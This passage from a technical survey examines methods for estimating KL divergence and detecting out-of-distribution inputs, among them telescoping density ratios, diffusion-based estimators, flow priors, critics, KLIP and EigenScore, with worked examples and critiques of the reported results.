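Suppose the training and out-of-distribution inputs lie on two parallel lines in a plane, as in the earlier example, with the lines 0.1 units apart and the inputs distributed the same way along each. D(P‖Q) is infinite. A kernel density estimate with Gaussian bumps of standard deviation h blurs both lines, so with plenty of data the estimated divergence is about 0.1²/(2h²), which is finite and depends on the choice of h.

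| Bump width h | Estimated divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 |

The data are the same in every row, so the estimate depends entirely on the chosen width. Other methods have a similar hidden setting. A Gaussian fitted to fewer images than each image has pixel values has a covariance matrix with determinant zero, which makes the formula unusable. Software often avoids this by adding a small constant to every variance, and that constant acts like h². If a classifier separates the samples perfectly, doubling its log-odds always lowers its training loss, so the estimate depends on when training stops.

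Camera noise moves real images slightly off any thin set. This may give every picture some tiny probability and make the divergence finite, but it can still be very large. Suppose the noise in each of an image's 3,072 values has a standard deviation of one grey level out of 256. A new sensor adds a faint checkerboard pattern that raises or lowers each value by two levels, and the training images vary along this pattern only because of noise. Each value then adds 2 nats to the divergence, for a total of 6,144, although a person would hardly see the difference.

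A sample of 50,000 training images without the new sensor's checkerboard pattern isn't enough to determine the divergence. The divergence could be infinite if the old sensor could never produce the pattern, or 6,144 nats if noise could produce it. If, on average, one training image in 50,000 came from the new sensor, the divergence would be at most 10.8 nats, yet there would be a 37% chance that a sample of 50,000 contained no such image.

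## What makes high-dimensional estimates more reliable?

Some methods estimate the density ratio differently, and others solve an easier problem instead. Most require extra models, data or settings to tune.

### Bridging the gap in steps

A classifier learns the density ratio badly when the two data sets are too easy to separate. Rhodes and colleagues therefore place a chain of intermediate data sets between the new data and the training data, so that neighbours in the chain are hard to tell apart. If the intermediate densities are p₁ to p_(m−1), they cancel in the sum

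ln[p/q] = ln[p/p₁] + ln[p₁/p₂] + … + ln[p_(m−1)/q].

A separate classifier estimates each term, and averaging the sum of these estimates over new inputs gives an estimate of D(P‖Q). The method is called telescoping density-ratio estimation because the middle terms cancel.

The intermediate data are mixtures of real samples. For continuous inputs, the program pairs a random new input x with a random training input z and computes √(1 − α²) x + αz, where α rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. If x and z have the same variance, so does every mixture, so a classifier can't use spread to tell neighbouring mixtures apart. For discrete inputs, the program replaces more of x's coordinates with z's at each step. The classifiers share most of their layers, but each has its own small output stage.

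Suppose the new data follow N(10, 1) and the training data follow N(0, 1), so the divergence between them is 50 nats. Nine intermediate data sets, all with variance 1, can have means of 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The divergence between each neighbouring pair is then only 0.5 nats, which a classifier can easily estimate.

Rhodes and colleagues tried the method on the example from the last section in which P has a standard deviation of one millionth. Telescoping with 100 samples estimated the ratio better than a single classifier with 100,000. On correlated Gaussians with 320 coordinates, its estimate came close to the true value of about 80 nats. In both tests, the formula for each log ratio already had the right mathematical form.

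In a more realistic test, Rhodes and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, then corrected it using the estimated ratio between the digits' density and the Gaussian's. Telescoping raised the average log-likelihood of a digit by about 360 nats, while a single classifier raised it by between 0 and 27 nats, depending on how they calculated the likelihood. No correction can raise the average by more than the true divergence of the digits from the Gaussian, so if the likelihood estimates are right, that divergence is at least about 360 nats.

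How the chain of intermediate data sets is built matters more for measuring a divergence than for modelling images. With a better starting distribution than the Gaussian, varying the number of intermediate data sets from 5 to 30 changed the result by at most 0.03 bits per pixel. That is up to 16 nats over 784 pixels, though Rhodes and colleagues call the change minor. Mixing the raw pixels instead of a transformed version worsened the result by about 54 nats.

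### Ratios far from their training inputs

In the example with means of 10 and 0, the ten neighbouring divergences add up to only 5 nats, while the true divergence is 50. The other 45 nats come from evaluating every log ratio on the new inputs, which lie around 10. The last classifier in the chain learns to separate means of 1 and 0, and hardly any of its training inputs exceed 4. The correct log ratio for that pair, x − 0.5, averages 9.5 on the new data. If the classifier's slope is 10% too steep, its error is 0.05 nats at x = 1 but 0.95 at x = 10.

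In their telescoping paper, Rhodes and colleagues noted this mismatch but reported that it caused no trouble in their experiments, perhaps because the classifiers share layers. Srivastava and colleagues, a team that includes Rhodes and both coauthors of that paper, later found that it does cause trouble. They built a chain of three intermediate data sets between narrow bell curves centred on −1 and 1. All four classifiers were accurate on their own training inputs, but they and their sum were inaccurate on inputs from the two ends.

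One alternative is a single classifier with one class for the new data, one for the training data and one for each auxiliary data set. If the classes are equally large, an ideal classifier gives each class a probability proportional to its density at the input. Suppose it gives an input a 30% chance of being new data, 1% of being training data and 69% of being auxiliary data. The density ratio p/q is then 30, and its natural logarithm is about 3.4.

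The auxiliary data must overlap with both P and Q. In one dimension, Srivastava and colleagues drew them from a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve whose very heavy tails fill the gap between P and Q. In higher dimensions, they mixed samples from P and Q, much as telescoping does. The table gives their results for Gaussian data, in nats.

| Data | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multi-class |
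|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coordinate | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 coordinate, further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 coordinates, equal means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 coordinates, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160 coordinates, equal means | 40 | 21 | 34 | 39 |
| 160 coordinates, different means | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
| 320 coordinates, equal means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 coordinates, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

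The multi-class method gives much closer estimates when the means differ, but telescoping was slightly closer with 320 coordinates and equal means. The multi-class method overestimates in some cases and underestimates in others, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that they have no bound on its errors.

It is less clear that the auxiliary data explain this accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the method recovers the ratio wherever any of the classes has positive density, but the proof assumes unlimited data, in which case an ordinary classifier would also recover the ratio on new inputs. In the first row, the log density of Q at a typical new input is about −200. That number cannot be learned from samples, because the loss only requires the probability of "training data" to be close to zero there. The estimate was correct because the classifier's scores were quadratic functions of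 the input. This is the correct form for Gaussians, so a curve fitted near the training data also holds far away from them. This would also explain their finding that 1,000 samples gave the same answer as 100,000.

The form chosen for the score does not have to be exactly right. With Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians, quadratic scores gave estimates of 49.0 nats when the true divergence was 51.3, and 113.5 nats when it was 103.1. Photographs, however, depart much further from a quadratic form.

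Both teams also tested neural networks on pairs of grids filled with characters from many alphabets. Each position in the second grid shows the letter after the one in the first, so the mutual information is known. Rhodes and colleagues found telescoping accurate up to about 35 nats, and a simple classifier using the learned features identified more than 97% of the characters. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test, telescoping reached only 91% with four characters per grid and 85% with nine, against nearly 100% for their own multi-class method. The difference between the two teams' telescoping results suggests that implementation details can affect accuracy considerably. Merging all the auxiliary classes into one lowered the multi-class method's accuracy from 100% to 86.7%.

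### Changing the loss

Perhaps the trouble lies in KL-based losses, since rare training inputs can dominate the average of e^f for a critic f. Kitazawa (2024), in *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation*, tried a loss based on α-divergence, a relative of KL that stays finite even when the distributions don't overlap. For α = ½, the loss is

2 E_P[e^(−f/2)] + 2 E_Q[e^(f/2)],

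and it is lowest when f is the log density ratio. Halving the exponent makes rare inputs less influential. The loss also can't fall below zero, whereas a critic that memorises its samples can push the KL loss towards minus infinity. The α-divergence itself is at most 4, and the number of samples needed to estimate it doesn't grow exponentially with KL.

In Kitazawa's experiments, training was stable when α was between 0 and 1. He then tested accuracy on three-dimensional Gaussians with true KL divergences from 1.8 to 31.8 nats, using 10,000 samples per data set. For both losses, the errors in the estimated density ratio rose steeply with the KL divergence, partly because typical ratios reach the trillions at 31.8 nats. But the two losses also gave nearly identical estimates of the divergence, and Kitazawa concluded that accuracy depends mainly on the KL divergence in the data.

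The new loss has the same weakness as the classifier's, because once f is large on the new inputs, raising it further barely improves the loss. α-divergence is easier to estimate than KL because it hardly depends on how extreme the ratios are, but estimating KL requires that information. The test used only three coordinates, so it shows that a large divergence causes estimation problems even in low dimensions.

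### Asking which of two data sets is closer

Sometimes a developer doesn't need the divergence itself. A hospital choosing between a model trained on data set A and one trained on data set B may only want to know which set its own patients resemble more. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* treats this as a problem in its own right. If A and B have densities a and b, the quantity is

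E_P[ ln( a(x)/b(x) ) ] = D(P‖B) − D(P‖A),

which is positive when the new data are closer to A. The density of the new data cancels. The KL reduction that Xie and colleagues used to compare training texts is a quantity of this kind.

The obvious method is to train a classifier to separate A from B and average its log-odds over the new data. Suppose A is N(1, 1), B is N(0, 1) and the new data are N(3, 1). The correct answer is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 nats, but as in the telescoping problem, the classifier trains on inputs near 0 and 1 and must give accurate values near 3.

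The paper's remedy is to send the chain of intermediate data sets from A to B through the new data. The program gradually mixes in new inputs and then removes them, so the path looks like two sides of a triangle with P at the corner. The classifiers then train partly on the kind of input they will later be used on.

The researchers applied this change to several existing estimators, including telescoping and the multi-class method. They tested it on simple synthetic data, summaries of handwritten digits (14 numbers each), summaries of encyclopedia articles (64 numbers each) and simulated movements of a pendulum, but not on raw images. To know the true values, they trained generative models with computable densities and drew the test data from those. In the digit and article tests, A and B contained the same classes in different proportions, and the divergence between them was typically 0.8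 to 19 nats. The triangular versions usually had smaller errors, and in a test with Gaussians the advantage generally grew with the divergence. Some versions did worse, including the multi-class one in a simulated grid world. The triangular path also adds settings that need tuning.

The paper also proves limits on how well anyone can estimate the quantity. Suppose an engineer knows A and B exactly and has N new inputs. Any confidence interval that is valid for every P must then usually be at least

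[ D(A‖B) + D(B‖A) ] / N

wide. Replacing a share 1/N of the new data with A or with B changes the answer, and N samples may well not show it. With 20 nats in each direction and 1,000 new inputs, the minimum width is only 0.04 nats, and the paper itself calls this bound weak.

A second theorem gives a much larger minimum width, D(P‖A) + D(P‖B) − 2 ln N. The paper states it for the same setting, in which the engineer knows A and B exactly, but it can't be right there. If A and B are identical, the difference between the two divergences is zero, so a tiny interval around zero is always correct, however far away the new data are. The bound does hold if the engineer has only N samples from each of A and B, because McAllester and Stratos's mixing argument then applies to both. With 50,000 samples of each and new data 20 nats from both, the interval must usually be at least 18 nats wide. A guarantee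 about which data set is closer is therefore subject to the same limit as a guarantee about the divergence.

### Comparing two denoisers

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, can be used to calculate KL without a density ratio. They use the score, which is the gradient of the log density, ∇ ln p(x). At each input, the score points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. For N(m, 1), the score at x is m − x.

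Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the new and training inputs, and call the resulting densities p_σ and q_σ. Then

D(P‖Q) = ∫₀^∞ E[ ‖∇ ln p_σ(x_σ) − ∇ ln q_σ(x_σ)‖² ] σ dσ,

where x_σ is a new input with noise added. Noise makes the two distributions more alike, and their divergence falls from D(P‖Q) towards zero as σ grows. The integrand is the rate at which it falls, so the integral recovers the whole divergence. For N(1, 1) and N(0, 1), the scores differ by 1/(1 + σ²) everywhere, and the integral is 0.5 nats, as it should be. Half of that comes from noise levels below 1.

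A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and this gives us the score, ∇ ln p_σ(x_σ), because the best guess at the clean image, given a noisy image x_σ, is x_σ + σ²∇ ln p_σ(x_σ). An engineer with one diffusion model for the new data and another for the training data can run both on the same noisy new images and measure how much the denoised images differ.

In *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025) applied this to image reconstruction, such as filling in missing parts of a picture or recovering an MRI scan from incomplete measurements. Clean images are often unavailable for these tasks, so the researchers derived a version of the identity that needs only incomplete ones. It assumes that the measurements together cover every part of the image and that they share a common mathematical basis, as images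 with missing patches and MRI measurements do.

Shoushtari and colleagues trained separate diffusion models on animal faces, faces from works of art and microscope images, then used them to estimate the KL divergence between each collection and a new set of photographs of human faces. Estimates from incomplete pictures stayed close to those from clean ones and ranked the three collections in the same order, even when only a fifth of each picture was left. The estimated divergences between brain scans and scans of knees and prostates also stayed consistent.

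Once the models were trained, 20 incomplete images were enough for a stable estimate. But one of those models has to learn the distribution of the new data, which normally takes a large collection of images that a hospital wouldn't have a week after installing a new scanner.

The absolute values also look doubtful. In one test, apparently of human faces against animals, the estimate was about 2. If that meant 2 nats, the data-processing inequality would imply that any region containing all the human faces also contains at least 13% of the animal pictures. Even a simple classifier can separate the two far better. The values may be on some other scale, or the animal model's scores may be wrong on human faces because it never trained on any. At low noise levels, such errors come from the same mismatch as in telescoping.

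Data that lie on thin sets are also still a problem. For the two parallel lines 0.1 units apart, the integral is infinite. Starting the integral at a minimum noise level s makes the result finite, but the result then depends on s exactly as the kernel estimate in the last section depended on the bump width.

A lower divergence also did not always mean better reconstructions. Faces from works of art had the lowest divergence, but the model trained on animals filled in human faces slightly better than the model trained on art, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of accuracy in decibels) of 25.84 against 25.49. Fine-tuning the animal model on 128 incomplete human faces lowered its divergence and raised its ratio to 26.52, while a model trained on human faces reached 28.36.

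### Compressing the inputs first

The easiest way to make the estimates more reliable is to compare a few features of each input instead of the whole input. By the data-processing inequality, this can hide a shift but can't create one.

The amount of divergence a feature loses depends little on how much it compresses the data. In the last section's example, 3,072 independent Gaussian coordinates each shift by 0.2 standard deviations, for a total divergence of 61 nats. The average of all the coordinates is a single number, but it keeps all 61 nats because every coordinate shifts the same way. Projecting the inputs onto a random direction also gives a single number, but it keeps only 0.02 nats on average. The average of the first half of the coordinates minus the average of the second half keeps none of the divergence.

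An engineer who doesn't know the shift in advance can't pick the best feature. *A Self-Organizing Clustering System for Unsupervised Distribution Shift Detection* (Basterrech, Clemmensen and Rubino, 2024) derives a feature from the data with a self-organising map. This is a grid of units, each holding a list of numbers as long as an input. During training, the program finds the unit closest to each input and moves that unit and its neighbours on the grid a little towards the input, until the grid spreads over the data. Afterwards, the program averages the distances from each input to all the units, which gives one number per input. It treats the numbers in each batch of data as Gaussian and calculates the KL divergence between consecutive batches with the standard formula for Gaussians.

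The calculation is fast, and sampling noise is small. With no shift and 1,000 inputs in each batch, the estimate averages about 0.002 nats, compared with about 100 for a full Gaussian fit to 3,072 coordinates, even with 50,000 inputs. Basterrech and colleagues also tried the variance and two higher moments of the distances, but the mean distance alone clearly separated ordinary handwritten digits from adversarial ones.

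Still, a single average distance can miss large shifts. If a map has two units, at −1 and 1, every input between them has an average distance of 1, so the data could move from one end of that range to the other without changing the feature. The Gaussian assumption is also questionable. Basterrech and colleagues justify it with the central limit theorem, which requires the distances to be nearly independent, but they are all measured from the same input. Comparing neighbouring batches can also hide slow drift. If the mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of ten steps, the divergence is only 0.005 nats per step but 0.5 nats between the first and last batches.

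Features from a trained neural network are the more common choice for images. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) examined the layer just before the final decision in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They averaged each unit's activation over 100 images of a concept and divided by the total across units to get a profile that sums to one. They then calculated the KL divergence of each test image's profile from the concept's profile.

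When the reference profile came from Indian roads, pictures of Turkish roads had clearly higher values than other pictures of Indian roads. With a reference profile from sleeping cats, however, sleeping and standing cats had almost the same values. Ponde and colleagues suggest that training did not require the networks to separate cats by pose, whereas the road pictures differ in vegetation, vehicles and markings. Ignoring pose helps a classifier that only has to recognise cats, but a camera meant to detect when a patient in an animal hospital stops getting up would miss that change if it relied on these features.

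Unlike in the other uses of KL, the "distribution" here is the pattern of activity across units for one image, rather than the frequency of different images. Activations of 4, 4 and 2 in three units give a profile of 40%, 40% and 20%, as do activations of 8, 8 and 4. The result is therefore not an estimate of D(P‖Q), and the data-processing inequality doesn't make it a lower bound either.

For language models, Ponde and colleagues compared distributions over inputs. They sorted each unit's activations for 100 sentences per topic into 50 bins, calculated the divergence between two topics for each unit, and averaged over the units. By this measure, hateful and non-hateful tweets were closer together than any two of the academic topics. But with so few sentences per bin, sampling noise alone would add roughly half a nat, by the approximation given earlier for binned data. Averaging over separate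 units also ignores correlations between them. When the researchers compared correlations and variances instead, they found weak evidence of a difference between the two groups of tweets in one model (p = 0.025) and almost none in the other (p = 0.13). A statistic calculated from the features can therefore miss a shift that is present in them.

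## Can the divergence show that a single input is out-of-distribution?

KL divergence can't directly show that a single input is out-of-distribution, because it compares two distributions and one input is not a distribution. We can treat the input x as a distribution that always produces x. If inputs are discrete, the divergence of that distribution from the training distribution Q is −ln Q(x), which only measures how rare x was in training. For example, a badger from the wildlife camera would score 2.3 nats, even though one in ten training pictures shows a badger. If inputs are continuous, the divergence is infinite for every x, including those in the training data.

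The log density ratio, ln[p(x)/q(x)], applies to a single input, but it depends on the new distribution P, and one input provides very little information about P. A detector based on KL therefore has to either estimate P from a group of new inputs or compute a different distribution from the single input, such as a classifier's probabilities for the input's label.

### Why a high likelihood can mislead

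The simplest alternative is to model the training distribution and flag any input with a low likelihood, meaning a low density under the model. A normalizing flow is a neural network suited to this. It turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers by a calculation that can run in both directions. Training adjusts the network until the lists for training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian, called the prior. Running the network backwards on Gaussian noise then generates new images. The log-likelihood of an image is

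ln q(x) = ln N(z; 0, I) + ln |det(∂z/∂x)|,

where N(z; 0, I) is the prior's density and the determinant corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined Glow, a flow trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. Glow assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 photographs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) had already reported this kind of anomaly. The result is puzzling because such a flow does not produce house numbers when it is run in reverse to generate images.

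Part of the explanation is that likelihood mixes two quantities. Averaged over new data,

−E_P[ln q(x)] = H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where H(P) is the entropy of the new data. If the new images are much plainer than the training images, H(P) is low, and their average likelihood can be high even though D(P‖Q) is large.

For example, suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, and the new data have half the standard deviation in every dimension. D(P‖Q) is 244 nats, yet the new inputs have a log-likelihood 288 nats higher on average than the training inputs. The new inputs lie nearer the centre, where the density is highest. Training inputs almost never fall there, because the central region has very little volume.

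The typicality test is meant to avoid this problem by flagging a group of inputs if its average log-likelihood is unusually high or low. Zhang and colleagues defeated it by editing the images. When they doubled the contrast of the house numbers, the images' likelihoods fell into the same range as those of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They could do this for almost every pair of data sets they tried, without knowing the flow's parameters.

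### A group of new inputs against the training data

Zhang and colleagues, who also proved the earlier bounds for Gaussians, replace likelihood with KL. They run a group of new images through the flow, fit a Gaussian to the resulting lists, and compute the Gaussian's divergence from the prior with the standard formula. Invertible transformations don't change KL, so if the flow maps the training data very nearly onto the prior, the divergence of the new lists from the prior is close to D(P‖Q) for the images. Of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the lowest divergence from the prior. So with enough data to estimate the mean and covariance accurately, the formula gives a lower bound on the new lists' divergence from the prior, even if the lists are not Gaussian.

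This score can detect changes that likelihood misses because the prior's density depends only on the length of z, whereas KL also depends on correlations between the numbers in z. In the experiments, these numbers were more correlated for OOD images than for training images.

Small groups cause a problem because a covariance matrix estimated from five lists of 768 numbers has determinant zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut each list into 48 shorter ones of 16 numbers, so that five images supply 240 short lists. They use the result only as a score and don't claim that it accurately estimates the divergence for small groups. Each image has 3,072 values, so the 768 numbers can't be its full reversible code.

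The table gives the AUROC for groups of five images, with a flow trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random OOD case a higher score than a random in-distribution case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| New data | KL to the prior | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| House numbers, contrast doubled | 1.000 | 0.335 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.992 | 1.000 |
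| Celebrity faces, contrast cut to 30% | 0.843 | 0.284 |
| Mixed photographs (ImageNet) | 0.900 | 0.992 |

The typicality test was slightly better on unedited images and far worse on edited ones. Its AUROC on the edited images was 0.335, so the edited house numbers usually looked more typical than real CIFAR-10 photographs.

KL performed poorly on CIFAR-100, which has the same style of photograph as CIFAR-10 but different classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.70 even for groups of 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the flow, which had learned CIFAR-10 so poorly that it generated meaningless images. In that case the flow does not map the training data onto the prior, so the argument for the method no longer holds.

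In these tests, each group was either entirely in-distribution or entirely OOD. A real group might contain one OOD image and four in-distribution ones, and its score would not identify which image was OOD.

The same program can score a single image, using its 48 short lists as the sample. The distribution is then over parts of an image, so the score no longer estimates D(P‖Q). For the CIFAR-10 flow, the AUROC was 0.826 for house numbers, 0.852 for faces and 0.541 for CIFAR-100, which is barely above chance. Zhang and colleagues also ran a method that adjusts the likelihood for how well an image compresses, and it scored 0.807, 0.621 and 0.509 on the same three datasets. Its inventors had reported 0.950, 0.863 and 0.736, but with a modified flow.

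Single images were easier to identify as out-of-distribution when the two datasets were swapped. With the flow trained on house numbers, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.989.

### Each input's share of the divergence

A divergence estimated on a group of inputs can also give a score for each input. Garg and colleagues use the Donsker–Varadhan bound to fit a critic to each test set. The first term of that bound is the critic's average over the test set, so they use the critic's value for each input as its score. They flag an input if its score is higher than that of every known in-distribution input.

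They tested the critic with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The OOD images came from 51 data sets, including chest X-rays, handwriting, playing cards and film posters. With false alarms on 5% of ImageNet test images, the critic missed 4% of OOD images on average. The best of the other methods was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations in the network, and it missed 18%. Some other methods did better than the critic on individual data sets. On one collection of textures, for example, the best of them missed 12% and the critic missed 15%.

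However, the critic trained on the same test set it then scored, and every image in that set was OOD. This gave it an advantage over most of the other methods, which score each image without using the rest. Variants of the experiment show how much this advantage and the amount of in-distribution data affect the results.

| Version of the method | OOD images missed |
|---|---|
| New critic for each test set | 4% |
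| Same, with 3,000 ImageNet images added to each test set | 10% |
| One critic, fitted beforehand to altered ImageNet images | 12% |
| New critic for each test set, 1,000 in-distribution inputs | 15% |
| New critic for each test set, 100 in-distribution inputs | 31% |

Only the critic fitted beforehand works on a single image. It still missed fewer images than ReAct, though its results varied a lot between data sets.

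The length of training also affects false alarms. A few hundred updates were usually enough to fit the critic, and it then flagged hardly any in-distribution images. After thousands of updates, it began to separate images that were alike. Garg and colleagues had to overtrain it to reach the 5% false-alarm rate needed for the comparison.

### A large estimate by construction

Garg and colleagues also prove that with a slightly different cut-off, ln Σ e^f(z), the estimated divergence of the flagged inputs from the in-distribution set is always greater than ln N. Here f is the critic, and the sum runs over the N known in-distribution inputs z. With this cut-off, the method missed 8% of OOD images.

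The choice of cut-off guarantees this result, so it is not strong evidence of a shift. Every flagged input has a critic value above ln Σ e^f(z), so their average is above it too. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate subtracts the logarithm of the mean of e^f(z), which is ln Σ e^f(z) − ln N, from that average. The estimate must therefore exceed ln N.

The argument applies to any critic, including the earlier one that memorised its samples and assigned 50 to every new input and 0 to everything else. With 50,000 known inputs, the cut-off would be ln 50,000, or about 10.8. The program would therefore flag the whole test set and return an estimate of 50 nats, even if P and Q were identical. McAllester and Stratos's ceiling of ln N also means that such an estimate can't be treated as a guarantee.

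The default cut-off is the highest critic value among the known inputs, and with it the same reasoning shows only that the estimate is positive. Garg and colleagues think the theorem suggests that more in-distribution data will improve detection. Their experiments support this, but the theorem doesn't, because a larger N raises the estimate whether or not the flagged inputs are OOD. The critic's values are useful for ranking inputs, but they don't establish the size of the shift.

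### One scan and the images that could explain it

In medical imaging, a single case can give a distribution over possible images. A CT scanner measures X-rays that have passed through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs the image. With few angles, many images fit the same measurement y. *KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two distributions over images x. The prior p(x), learned by a diffusion model from healthy scans, describes what scans usually look like. The posterior p(x|y) describes which images remain plausible after the measurement. The divergence of the posterior from the prior should be larger when the measurement makes the reconstruction less like a normal scan.

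Suppose x is one number with prior N(0, 1), and y is x plus noise of standard deviation 1. The posterior is N(y/2, ½), and its divergence from the prior is y²/8 + 0.10 nats, which is 0.10 nats for y = 0 and 2.1 nats for y = 4.

The divergence also depends on the measurement's precision. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, an ordinary y = 0 would give 4.1 nats, because the measurement would rule out nearly all other values. Scores are therefore comparable only between scans taken the same way.

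The calculation needs only one diffusion model. To reconstruct an image, the program starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, it adds a correction that pulls the image towards the measurement. The divergence is a weighted sum of the squared sizes of these corrections, by the diffusion identity in the last section. Calculating it added only about 2% to the reconstruction time.

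A small tumour barely affects the total for a whole scan, so KLIP sums the corrections separately for each block of the image, and only over part of the process. Each sum is therefore part of the KL divergence. KLIP flags a scan if any block's sum exceeds a threshold.

Kheirandish and colleagues tested KLIP on 100 healthy liver scans and the same scans with realistic artificial tumours. Its AUROC for flagging scans with tumours was 0.776, compared with 0.602 for the full KL divergence and 0.535 for likelihood. Two detectors designed for factory inspection did no better than chance, even though they used the true images instead of the measurements. KLIP's improvement over KL was smaller for locating the tumour within a scan, where its AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.856 for KL calculated pixel by pixel.

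The results depend on the choice of blocks and steps, which the researchers made using artificial star shapes added to the scans. Choosing them on the tumours would have raised the AUROC for flagging scans to 0.87, but no hospital could do that for an abnormality it has never seen. With another diffusion model that learns small patches of the image, the same settings gave an AUROC of 0.502, about chance. The tests also used the same simulated scanner to produce the measurements and reconstruct the images, which Kheirandish and colleagues acknowledge makes the task easier than with real scans.

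### KL on a classifier's output

A classifier also produces a distribution from a single input, since it gives each of M labels a probability m_i. Tian and colleagues start from its divergence from the uniform distribution U, with U first:

D(U‖m) = −(1/M) Σ ln(M m_i).

If the wildlife classifier gives probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, the divergence is 0.93 nats, and if it gives 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is 0.01 nats. Detectors of this type treat a low value as a sign that the input is OOD.

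But this score measures the model's confidence. A blurred training picture of a fox may get a low score, and a picture of a lorry may get a high one if the classifier confidently labels it a deer. Doubling all the classifier's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities would leave its decisions unchanged but alter D(U‖m) for almost every input, although no data had shifted.

Tian and colleagues show that D(U‖m) is within ln M of the gap between the highest raw score and the average raw score. They write this gap as the product of the length of the network's feature vector, which they call a covariate shift score, and a factor that depends on the vector's direction, which they call a concept shift score. The algebra is correct, but the names depend on an expectation that unfamiliar styles shorten the vector and unfamiliar classes make its direction less distinct. Neither factor estimates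 a term in the chain rule for D(P‖Q).

Another detector, KL-Matching, compares the classifier's predicted probabilities for an input with the typical probabilities for each class. It can detect an unusual pattern of probabilities even if the classifier is fairly confident. However, it compares only predictions, so it can miss an out-of-distribution image that produces the same prediction as a very different image from the training distribution.

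In Garg and colleagues' test on 51 data sets, KL-Matching missed 46% of OOD images at the same 5% false-alarm rate. GradNorm, which measures how steeply the divergence between the output and a uniform distribution changes with the network's weights, missed 87%. Flagging images whose highest label probability was low missed only 32%, so using KL on the output gave no advantage in this test.

### The spread of possible clean images

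*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model to judge single images but doesn't calculate a divergence. Earlier detectors measured the length of the score, the log-density gradient that such a model learns. The diffusion identity for KL uses the difference between the scores of P and Q, but one model supplies only the score of Q. In the paper's tests with a model trained on CIFAR-10, score lengths overlapped heavily for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Scores were shorter for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10, so a detector that flags long scores would have ranked those two datasets in the wrong order.

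EigenScore adds noise to an image and estimates the spread of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. The covariance of those clean images is proportional to the denoiser's sensitivity, so EigenScore can estimate it without generating them. It changes the noisy image slightly in different directions and measures how much the denoised image changes. It keeps the variances in the few directions with the largest spread, averages over repeated draws of noise, compares the result with that for training images, and adds up these comparisons across several noise levels.

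Shoushtari and colleagues justify this with a formula that expresses KL as a total of excess denoising errors. The excess is how much more error a denoiser trained for the other distribution makes than one trained for the data being denoised. They conclude that a single denoiser makes larger errors on OOD inputs than on in-distribution inputs, but the formula doesn't imply this.

For example, let the training data follow N(0, 1) and the added noise have a standard deviation of 1. The best denoiser halves the noisy value, and its mean squared error on training data is 0.50. On plainer new data from N(0, 0.5²), its error is only 0.31. A denoiser made for the new data would have an error of 0.20, and KL depends on the gap between 0.31 and 0.20. But the original denoiser's error fell from 0.50 to 0.31 when the data shifted, for much the same reason that plain images can have high likelihoods.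 EigenScore would detect nothing here, because with Gaussian training data the estimated spread is the same for every input, even x = 100.

The evidence for EigenScore therefore comes from experiments with images. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.869 across 12 pairs of data sets, compared with 0.817 for DDPM-OOD, which checks how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. The gain was largest for CIFAR-100 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, where EigenScore reached 0.884 and DDPM-OOD 0.618. DDPM-OOD did better on house numbers, with 0.944 compared with 0.825 for EigenScore.

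Part of EigenScore's lead came from tuning the noise levels and the averaging for each pair of datasets on validation data. With one fixed setting, the average AUROC was 0.834, and the AUROC for faces against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.700 to 0.448, which is worse than chance. Using the average denoising error instead of the largest variances gave an average AUROC of 0.652.

### False alarms and data needs

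EigenScore and the flow can be compared on single images because both used CIFAR-10 as training data. They did almost equally well on house numbers (0.825 and 0.826), but EigenScore did far better on CIFAR-100 (0.884 against the flow's 0.541).

AUROC is a poor guide to how a detector performs at a low false-alarm rate, so the table shows roughly how many OOD cases each method would catch at a 5% false-alarm rate. Garg and colleagues measured this for their own method and for KL-Matching. The other figures are converted from AUROC, assuming that the scores for in-distribution and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width. The table doesn't rank the methods, because the tasks differ.

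| Method and OOD data | New data needed | Other needs | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL to a flow's prior, house numbers | Group of 5 | A flow that models the training data well | About 88% of groups |
| Same, single images | 1 image | Same | About 38% |
| Critic fitted to the test set, 51 data sets | A whole test set | Thousands of in-distribution inputs | 96% |
| Critic fitted beforehand, 51 data sets | 1 image | Same, and artificial OOD images | 88% |
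| KLIP, artificial tumours | 1 measurement | A diffusion model, the scanner's physics and tuned settings | About 28% |
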